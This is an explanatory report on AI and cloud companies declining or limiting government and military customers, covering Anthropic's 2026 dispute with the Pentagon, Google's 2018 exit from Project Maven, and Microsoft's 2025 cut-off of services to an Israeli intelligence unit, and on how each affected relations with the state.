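# Refusing a government customer: how it affects relations between AI labs and the state

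## What it means for an AI lab to refuse a government

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, sell them to governments as well as to businesses and the public. Their government customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies, and occasionally one wants to use a model in a way the lab will not accept. The lab can turn the work down or offer the model with some uses ruled out. Does either response calm relations between AI labs and the state, or make them worse?

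People in the industry disagree about what it means to refuse a government. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained a new military deal partly as an attempt to "de-escalate", and wrote that a good future requires "real and deep collaboration" between government and labs. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, had written in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would not drop two limits on military use despite the department's threats. The two positions still overlap, since Amodei wanted to go on selling to the military and OpenAI listed limits of its own.

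Both companies had started with the same kind of Pentagon award. On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out multi-step tasks. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the department may spend, according to CDAO (2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and that the department uses to try out technology.

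Six months later the department sought new terms in such contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. That term, also worded "all lawful purposes," lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no added limits from the vendor. Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics* described the department pressing all four labs to agree. Anthropic refused. The dispute shifted from contract terms to what a government may do to a supplier that refuses them when, on February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a security risk.

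### How a government gets a frontier model

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. A direct contract with the lab, like those of July 2025, is the simplest way for a government to get one, but much of the supply comes through other companies.

Cloud providers are one such route. Labs need security accreditation to sell to federal agencies, and the process is slow, so they have offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* explained. Cloud providers also host models for classified work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces the deployment of Anthropic's model, Claude, in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions to a November 2024 partnership.

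That partnership also involved an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system. Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's AI platform. Claude would run on servers accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for secret data. The government also runs its own platforms. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025, is meant to bring commercial models to 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Civilian agencies can buy from a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts kept by the General Services Administration (GSA), which added Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in August 2025.

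Whether a lab sells to an agency directly or through an integrator determines who has to refuse whom. A lab that sells through an integrator may have no contract with the agency that uses its model, and may learn of a disputed use late or secondhand. A government that wants to punish a lab can also pressure the contractors that offer its model.

### Where the limits sit

Most labs publish a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with their models, but a government customer's contract can loosen those rules. Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), for example, the company may let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. In deciding, Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, outside oversight, safeguards and willingness to keep talking to the company. Bans on disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations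 and the design or use of weapons stay in force.

Those published exceptions cover only models on a lower tier of Anthropic's risk scale, and they are a poor guide to what the Pentagon and the company were arguing about. Amodei named two excluded uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a longer list on CNBC in November 2026. He complained that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two accounts differ, possibly because Michael had the general terms in mind and Amodei the negotiated exceptions to them.

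Limits can also be technical. A lab's safety stack is the set of safeguards it runs around a model, such as training the model to decline certain requests and classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block them). Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two limits were both in the contract and in safeguards built into Claude. OpenAI relies on a contract, a safety stack that it controls and staff with security clearances, and it supplies its models only through the cloud. It argues that this helps keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the device itself. A contract clause helps only if somebody notices the breach and can act on it. A classifier works at the moment of use, but it checks only the request, not the operation the request is part of.

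Below, "refusal" means a company declining a customer's terms, not a model declining to answer. A company can refuse a customer's terms even if its models refuse fewer requests. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic advertised versions of Claude that "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and it later refused the Pentagon's terms. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) adds that Claude's published constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military. The constitution is therefore not evidence of how those models behave.

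### Withdrawal and conditional refusal

In a withdrawal, the developer stops serving a customer or leaves a project, as Google did when it decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. In a conditional refusal, the developer keeps selling but excludes named uses. Anthropic, for example, offered to keep supplying the Pentagon if its two exclusions stayed in place. A red line is a use the developer will not permit, whatever the customer offers or threatens.

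A conditional refusal is usually milder than a withdrawal for the lab, but a military customer may consider it worse. After a withdrawal the customer knows it has to find another supplier, whereas a conditional refusal leaves it dependent on a company that has kept a say over how it operates. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier can shape military decisions through its use restrictions, through updates that change what the model will do, and through the mere possibility of cutting off service. The customer may be unable to work out why a model suppressed an answer, and its staff may slowly adapt to the supplier's rules without anyone deciding that they should. None of this requires bad intent. Wei and Shu offer no experimental evidence, but their conceptual argument explains why officials might object to a limit on something they have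 no plans to do.

A conditional refusal can also lead the government to end the relationship. Amodei accepted that the department could choose other contractors and promised to help with a handover.

### What a government can do in reply

A government can accept the restrictions an AI lab sets. As Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the Pentagon originally agreed to the ones it later demanded Anthropic drop.

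A government that is refused can end the contract and buy elsewhere. How much that disrupts its work depends on how heavily daily operations rely on the model. One senior official told Axios that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass", and Trump's February order allowed up to six months for it. Wei and Shu propose that the state prepare by owning the software that routes tasks, applies rules, keeps logs and approves actions, with commercial models plugged in as interchangeable parts. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or left.

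The US government can respond to a refusal by designating the supplier a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude the company's products from its contracts on security grounds. This goes further than ending the government's own purchases because it also affects other companies. Tech Brew reported that Pentagon contractors would have to certify that they do not use Claude in their work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. A district court struck down one designation in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld the other in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request the government opposed on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

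The government can threaten to compel the sale. The Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, gives the president two relevant powers. The first puts the government's order ahead of other customers' orders for a product the company already sells, and agencies use it routinely. Under the second, which is much broader, the president can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate its services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary for national defense. Governments have rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and courts have hardly tested it.

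In Rozenshtein's analysis, the strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. If it wants Claude without the contractual limits, it can argue that this is the same model on different terms. Anthropic can reply that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell to anyone, and the regulations by default let a company reject orders for items it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. The government would have a weaker case if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to make one might also raise free-speech problems.

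Rozenshtein also notes that the threat can work without a court ever ruling on it. Hegseth made the threat in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated that October, includes no order under the act in its account of federal actions.

Amodei called it contradictory to label Claude both a security risk and essential to national security, and Rozenshtein found the two labels hard to reconcile. Michael partly answered this objection on CNBC by attributing the risk to the limits on Claude's use. If the department and its contractors cannot use a product for what they need, he said, "they're a risk to our supply chain".

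Finally, a government can regulate, though not necessarily against the lab's interests. MeriTalk describes bills by Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand that would restrict military AI directly, including limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic asked for. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Purchasing rules can work against the lab by requiring every vendor to accept any lawful use.

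### Telling better relations from worse

Different offices control the government's responses to a refusal, and they do not always agree. In April 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary met with Amodei, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a possible thaw. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Two days later, Michael posted that the company was still a designated risk, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026). Any claim that a refusal improved or damaged relations with "the state" therefore has to specify which part of the government is involved.

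It also has to name a measure. Five are useful for comparing cases:

- Contracts that a government signs, renews or cancels. Their dollar value can mislead. The $200 million ceiling was small next to the $14 billion a year at which Anthropic's revenue was running in February 2026.
- Sanctions, such as designations, bans on use and export controls, and whether officials later lift them.
- Access to models, meaning what the government can actually run. This can outlast a formal break: Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed.
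- The terms a government offers afterwards, to the lab that refused and to its competitors.
- Working contact between officials and labs, from meetings to joint testing.

Even with good measures, nobody can observe what would have happened without the refusal. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order went out before the February rupture and covered every vendor, so some friction was likely whatever Anthropic did. The record is also skewed, because a limit that a customer quietly accepts makes no news. The known cases are mostly ones that went wrong or that a company chose to publicize. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included the two disputed uses, yet the open dispute came only in 2026. That is evidence against treating the refusal alone as the cause, but it is not decisive, since a limit may start to cause friction only once a military has come to depend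 on the model.

The July 2025 awards allow a rough comparison, because four labs received awards with the same ceiling that month and later faced the same demand. But in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems, so a refusal by Anthropic was harder for the Pentagon to work around than the same refusal by any of the other three would have been.

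## Google leaves Project Maven, 2018

When Google left Project Maven in 2018, other companies took over its work. The Pentagon had started the program in April 2017. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. The Pentagon first aimed to detect up to 38 categories of object, according to press coverage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*.

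Maven's early software was poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes an early deployment in Somalia where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Still, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The software spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, though many potential users remained reluctant. When Google's staff began to protest, the military was still trying the tool out and did not yet depend on it.

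### The contract and the protest

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor. It said publicly that it was supplying TensorFlow APIs, which let a customer build on Google's machine-learning software. Internal documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) show that Google's engineers were also working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" than detecting and tracking objects.

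The leaked emails also show that Google's initial share was $15 million over 18 months, and that its business development staff expected revenue to grow to $250 million a year. They called Maven "directly related" to a far larger cloud contract that Google wanted. The deal ran through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and barred press releases without mutual consent. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but Google did not do so.

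*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) broke the news of Google's involvement in Project Maven on March 6, 2018, a week after word of the project spread on an internal mailing list. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Thousands of employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

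The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, according to The Washington Times (2018), and more than 4,000 by the start of June, according to Fortune (2018). About a dozen employees resigned, according to Alba in *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. Academics wrote their own letter, which had over 700 signatures by the time Google made its decision. The Arms Control Association put the total at more than 1,000.

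On June 1 Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google therefore broke no agreement and gave the Pentagon nine months' notice. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI work.

### The AI Principles and the JEDI contract

Later that month Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Two broader exclusions covered overall harm and breaches of international law and human rights. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans'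 healthcare, and search and rescue.

The weapons clause set a firm limit, but it isn't obvious whether Maven crossed it. Software that labels trucks in a video injures nobody, though it can help someone decide what to strike. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led Maven, denied that it was a weapons project. Kraus notes that Gen. Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of a later version to help Ukraine find Russian targets, readily agreed that it was a weapons system. The surveillance clause was even vaguer. In Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written a letter from academics to Google's management, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but asked of the surveillance clause, "Who and what dictates the norm?"

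On October 8, 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications.

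The second reason might have been enough on its own. Google had provisional certification for data needing "moderate" security, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances, Firstpost reported. Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. A spokesman said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if several vendors could have shared the work (Bloomberg, excerpted in pbokelly, 2018, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition*). That same week, Black said Google was "heavily pursuing" government contracts that used several clouds (Edwards, 2018). Google cited its principles, but it was also badly placed to win, so JEDI is weak evidence that it was turning away from the military on principle.

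### The reaction in Washington

Critics in Washington often brought up Maven together with Google's business in China. On June 20, 2018, four Republican members of Congress and one Democrat wrote to Pichai about Google's partnership with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They argued that Maven made US targeting more accurate and helped reduce civilian casualties. They regretted Google's decision to leave, but were "even more disappointed" that the company seemed more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the US military (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2018).

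The criticism grew sharper in March 2019, the month the Maven contract ended. At a Senate hearing, Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Defense Department while doing work in China that benefited the Chinese government. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary (not Maven's Jack Shanahan), answered, "I haven't heard the word refuse," but he did see "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". Gen. Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Google's work in China was "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military". *In Exchange with Hawley* (2019), from the senator's office, contains the exchange.

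President Trump also criticized Google on Twitter, writing "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U.S. Terrible!", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. Military Times (2019) reported that within two weeks of the hearing, Trump had met Pichai and tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

The dispute resumed that July, when the investor Peter Thiel accused Google of treason and Trump said that his administration would "take a look". Thiel had an interest in the matter as a founder of Palantir, which was by then working on Maven. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin soon said that he and Trump had looked into Google's work in China and found nothing of concern. He added that the company was still working with the Defense Department, according to The Daily Beast. But two days later Trump tweeted that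 there "may or may not be" national security concerns, as reported in The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019).

There is no public record of a formal penalty for leaving Maven. The government did not designate Google a security risk or bar it from contracts. It is also hard to tell how much of the anger at Google was about Maven, because its work in China would have drawn criticism anyway.

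### What happened to the work, and to Google

Google helped with the handover. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, so the company interpreted its principles as allowing it to supply basic computing for Maven.

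Google's algorithms also stayed in use. Kraus writes that they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its work on Maven. The acquisition seems to have cut off the software more abruptly than the staff protest had.

Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in, although Google's emails show that Amazon already had some Maven work in 2017. Palantir gained the most. It began building a display platform for Maven in 2018, when its business with the Pentagon appeared to be winding down, and one person on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". That platform became the Maven Smart System, which the military still uses. Defense News (2019)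 reported that Palantir's advertisements during the December 2019 Army-Navy football game appeared to criticize Google.

Relations between Google and the officials it had worked with were better than the tweets suggested. Jack Shanahan and Walker appeared on stage together in November 2019, as FedScoop reported in *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. Shanahan blamed the break on a lack of transparency about the project, which had let others define it. He said Google's team had given Maven "tremendous support", and he was relieved that the break had come before a conflict or crisis in which the military needed help. Walker called the withdrawal a decision about "a discrete contract" and said Google was still working with the military on many other projects.

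Google returned to large defense contracts in December 2022, when it won a share of the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, according to The Next Web. Several vendors shared that contract, an arrangement Google had wanted for JEDI. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance was still in force, so it did not have to drop the pledge to win the work.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It did not mention pressure from the Pentagon in that explanation, and it made the change almost a year before Hegseth's order on "any lawful use". The Pentagon's GenAI.mil ran on Google's Gemini when it opened in December 2025.

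### Did the withdrawal do lasting harm?

Judged by contracts and sanctions, leaving Project Maven did not damage Google's relations with the state. Google faced no known penalty, kept its other military work and won a large contract within five years. It gave up the revenue its sales team had forecast for Maven, but that hurt the company more than its relations with the state.

Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, takes the opposite view, calling the damage "real and lasting". He writes that analysts went without tools they had been promised and that programs had to start over. Kraus reports that Manson found Google's algorithms still in use after the contract ended, which fits poorly with Wildeford's account. Wildeford cites no source for the disruption, while Manson interviewed hundreds of people.

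His other claim, about trust, is harder to dismiss. He thinks the episode left the Pentagon with a justified belief that Silicon Valley would abandon the military once supporting it became politically awkward. Some of the people involved did stay angry. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a Maven team member wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Jack Shanahan was calmer, but he still did not side with Google. He wrote in February 2026 that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "More so than I was to Google's in 2018", as Fortune (2026) reported. By then the department was buying from Google again despite the distrust. The distrust may still have made officials less patient with the next company that set limits, though nobody has shown that it did.

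### Did it achieve anything?

Kraus doubts that Google's withdrawal achieved much. He writes that its algorithms "still ended up in Afghanistan" and that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to replace the company. Maven later spread through every branch of the US military. A company that leaves a project also gives up whatever influence it had over it. Google won no limits on how the Pentagon used the technology, and there is no sign that it asked for any.

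But the employees wanted to keep their own company out of the business of war, not to stop Maven everywhere. In their letter, they anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, and replied that this "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", as quoted by Common Dreams (2018). By that standard they won a good deal, since the contract ended and Google made a public pledge that lasted more than six years.

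The claim that others simply took over Google's work is also hard to reconcile with the claim about Kabul. If they took over quickly enough for Google's withdrawal to make no difference, it can hardly have delayed Maven enough to cause deaths. The continued use of Google's algorithms suggests that any delay was modest, but there is too little public evidence to measure it.

The protest may also have made a second protest harder. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining power. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but the company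 went ahead.

### Why the Pentagon reacted differently in 2026

The government penalized Anthropic but not Google. Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the difference, but his defense officials and their policy on vendors' terms had changed.

Google was also much easier to replace than Anthropic. Black had described the original competition as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", so the Pentagon knew of other capable bidders. The software was also still unreliable. By early 2026, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and had no ready substitute on classified networks.

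The two companies also wanted different things. Google's management had wanted the Maven work but gave it up under pressure from staff, without asking the Pentagon to change anything. Anthropic wanted to stay, but on its own terms. Google had no say in operations after it left, so officials could not object to its having one.

Wildeford thought that punishing Anthropic would teach other labs to stay off classified networks: "Do what Google did with Maven and walk away." But OpenAI, xAI and Google itself later signed agreements for classified work.

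## Microsoft cuts off services to an Israeli military unit, 2025

Microsoft's refusal in 2025 was milder than Google's departure from Project Maven. The company disabled certain cloud and AI services for one unit of Israel's defense ministry but continued selling to the ministry. Press accounts all identified the unit as Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, though Microsoft did not name it in its announcement.

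### The phone call archive

The Guardian published the story on August 6, 2025, after a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, in late 2021 and backed a plan to give the unit a segregated area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit then built a system that records and keeps millions of mobile phone calls a day made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to intelligence sources quoted in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store a whole population's calls.

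The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. By July 2025, Azure data centers in the Netherlands and Ireland held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* converts this to about 200 million hours of audio, but The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* notes that it was unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare airstrikes. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit meant to store.

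### Two reviews

Microsoft had already reviewed its business with the Israeli military that year, after press reports and complaints from its own staff. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

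But the call archive was reportedly on Microsoft's own servers, so neither of those limits explains why the first review missed it. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing for investors by the company's critics, points out that the Guardian relied partly on internal Microsoft documents. At least some of the evidence was therefore inside the company during the first review.

Nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, reported the interim result to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Smith wrote that the review followed two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", and it does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's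 own financial statements, documents, emails and messages.

They found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Business records can show that a customer bought large amounts of storage and translation, but they may not show whose conversations it stored. Microsoft was apparently less cautious in private. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that it told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by keeping the surveillance data in Azure.

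### What stopped and what continued

Smith announced that Microsoft would "cease and disable" specific ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting the cybersecurity of Israel and other countries in the region.

The ministry kept access to the same broad kinds of product. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* still listed software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including language translation, among what it supplied. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the Israeli military's active subscriptions at 635 or more. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another subscription, according to the AP report in SecurityWeek,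 *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

Microsoft enforced an existing rule. Its standard terms already prohibited all customers, including the ministry, from conducting mass surveillance of civilians. The cut-off was therefore a conditional refusal, but an unusual one, because Microsoft imposed it years after the disputed use had begun. A company that enforces an existing term can present its decision as ordinary contract management. Smith did roughly that when he wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decided what to offer its customers. But losing a service it already relies on can be worse for a customer than being refused during a negotiation. Wei and Shu worry that a supplier of military AI can withdraw a service in the middle of operations, which describes Microsoft's action better than it describes Google's nine months'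 notice.

Microsoft also chose to act on the narrower of two possible complaints, mass surveillance. Its terms prohibit uses that inflict harm too, and the Guardian's sources had linked the archive to airstrikes, but the company did not publicly revise its May finding on harm. The investor briefing argues that the two complaints involved the same category of risk and that Microsoft should have reopened both. If Microsoft had concluded that Azure helped select targets, it would probably have found it much harder to limit its response to a few subscriptions, since other units also fight the war.

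### Pressure from staff and shareholders

Capital Brief's *Microsoft disables Israel defence ministry services after finding evidence of Gaza surveillance* reports that employees and outside activists had protested for nearly a year before the cut-off. In August 2025 protesters set up an encampment at the company's headquarters, and several occupied Smith's office and were arrested. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved. Hossam Nasr, a fired employee who helps organize the group No Azure for Apartheid, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that "the vast majority" of the military contract remained.

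Shareholders had also acted before the Guardian's story. Fifty-nine of them, holding more than $80 million in shares, filed a proposal on July 1 asking Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers' misuse of its products. The board opposed the proposal, which won 26.34% of the vote at the annual meeting that December, according to Microsoft's official count. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had backed it, and GeekWire called that support rare for a first-time filing. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed it and said it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel.

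Staff complaints helped prompt the May review, which changed nothing. The press investigation prompted the second review, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The reporting therefore looks like the immediate cause of the cutoff. The protests and the shareholder filing may have made the story harder to dismiss, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

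### Israel's response and the move to other clouds

Israel does not appear to have punished Microsoft. Berger writes that the military did not respond on the record at first. Unnamed officials, however, told Israeli media that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage" to operational capabilities. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* quotes the defense ministry as saying it had acted "to ensure there would be no harm".

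Officials in that position would say so whether or not it was true. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted a short-term drop in the efficiency of the intelligence analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza. Israeli commentators were more alarmed than the officials. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, warned that other parts of the country's defenses were exposed in the same way. Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* conveyed resentment as well as fear, since Unit 8200 veterans had founded several of the startups on which Microsoft built its cybersecurity business.

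The archive seems to have left Microsoft before the cut-off. The Guardian reported that the data had apparently moved out of the Netherlands soon after its August story, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's 2026 summary mentions the reported plan to use a competitor's cloud but doesn't name Amazon. Neither account confirms that the data went to Amazon.

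Amazon was a natural destination. In 2021 Israel had chosen Amazon and Google over Microsoft for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract for its public sector and military worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). In October 2025 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that the Nimbus terms forbid the two companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials had asked for this because they feared the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders, according to the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Google disputed the story in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google and Amazon respond to allegations of an illegal 'secret code'*, saying that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract" and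 that its usual terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus.

If the Guardian is right, Israel had prepared for a vendor's refusal four years before Microsoft's. The reported clause apparently left vendors' limits in writing but took away their means of enforcing them, whereas the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon later sought would have required vendors to drop their limits. The clause also gave the ministry an alternative to Microsoft, which may be one reason the ministry stayed calm.

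### Through 2026

The consequences inside Microsoft took longer to appear. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, was leaving after an investigation into the office's work with the defense ministry. Headquarters suspected that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office under its French one. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

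Globes also cited estimates that defense units had recently shifted much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with basic products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, since the government had been steering public bodies toward the Nimbus providers since 2021. The ministry had resisted pressure from finance officials to replace Microsoft's office software with Google's.

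Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and the ministry had been free to submit evidence that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft promised tighter reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks on existing work, clearer guidance for staff and a new channel for their concerns. It also said it would examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This may be important because an employee cleared by a foreign military may know things about a project that they cannot tell headquarters.

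Microsoft's limited refusal kept the Israeli military as a customer but did not satisfy the people who had demanded it. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that Microsoft's June summary gave no specific findings, no deadlines and no answer on whether the archive had informed targeting. The group's allies refiled the shareholder proposal, this time backed by holders of more than $300 million in shares, for a vote on December 8, 2026. The board again recommended rejection. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protest organizers were still calling for a complete break with the Israeli military in August.

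### Why Israel is an easier customer to refuse than Washington

By the measures used for Google, relations between Microsoft and the Israeli state held up fairly well. The state imposed no known sanction, the two sides kept talking, and the contract looked likely to continue in reduced form. A company can evidently refuse one use by one unit and still do business with the state.

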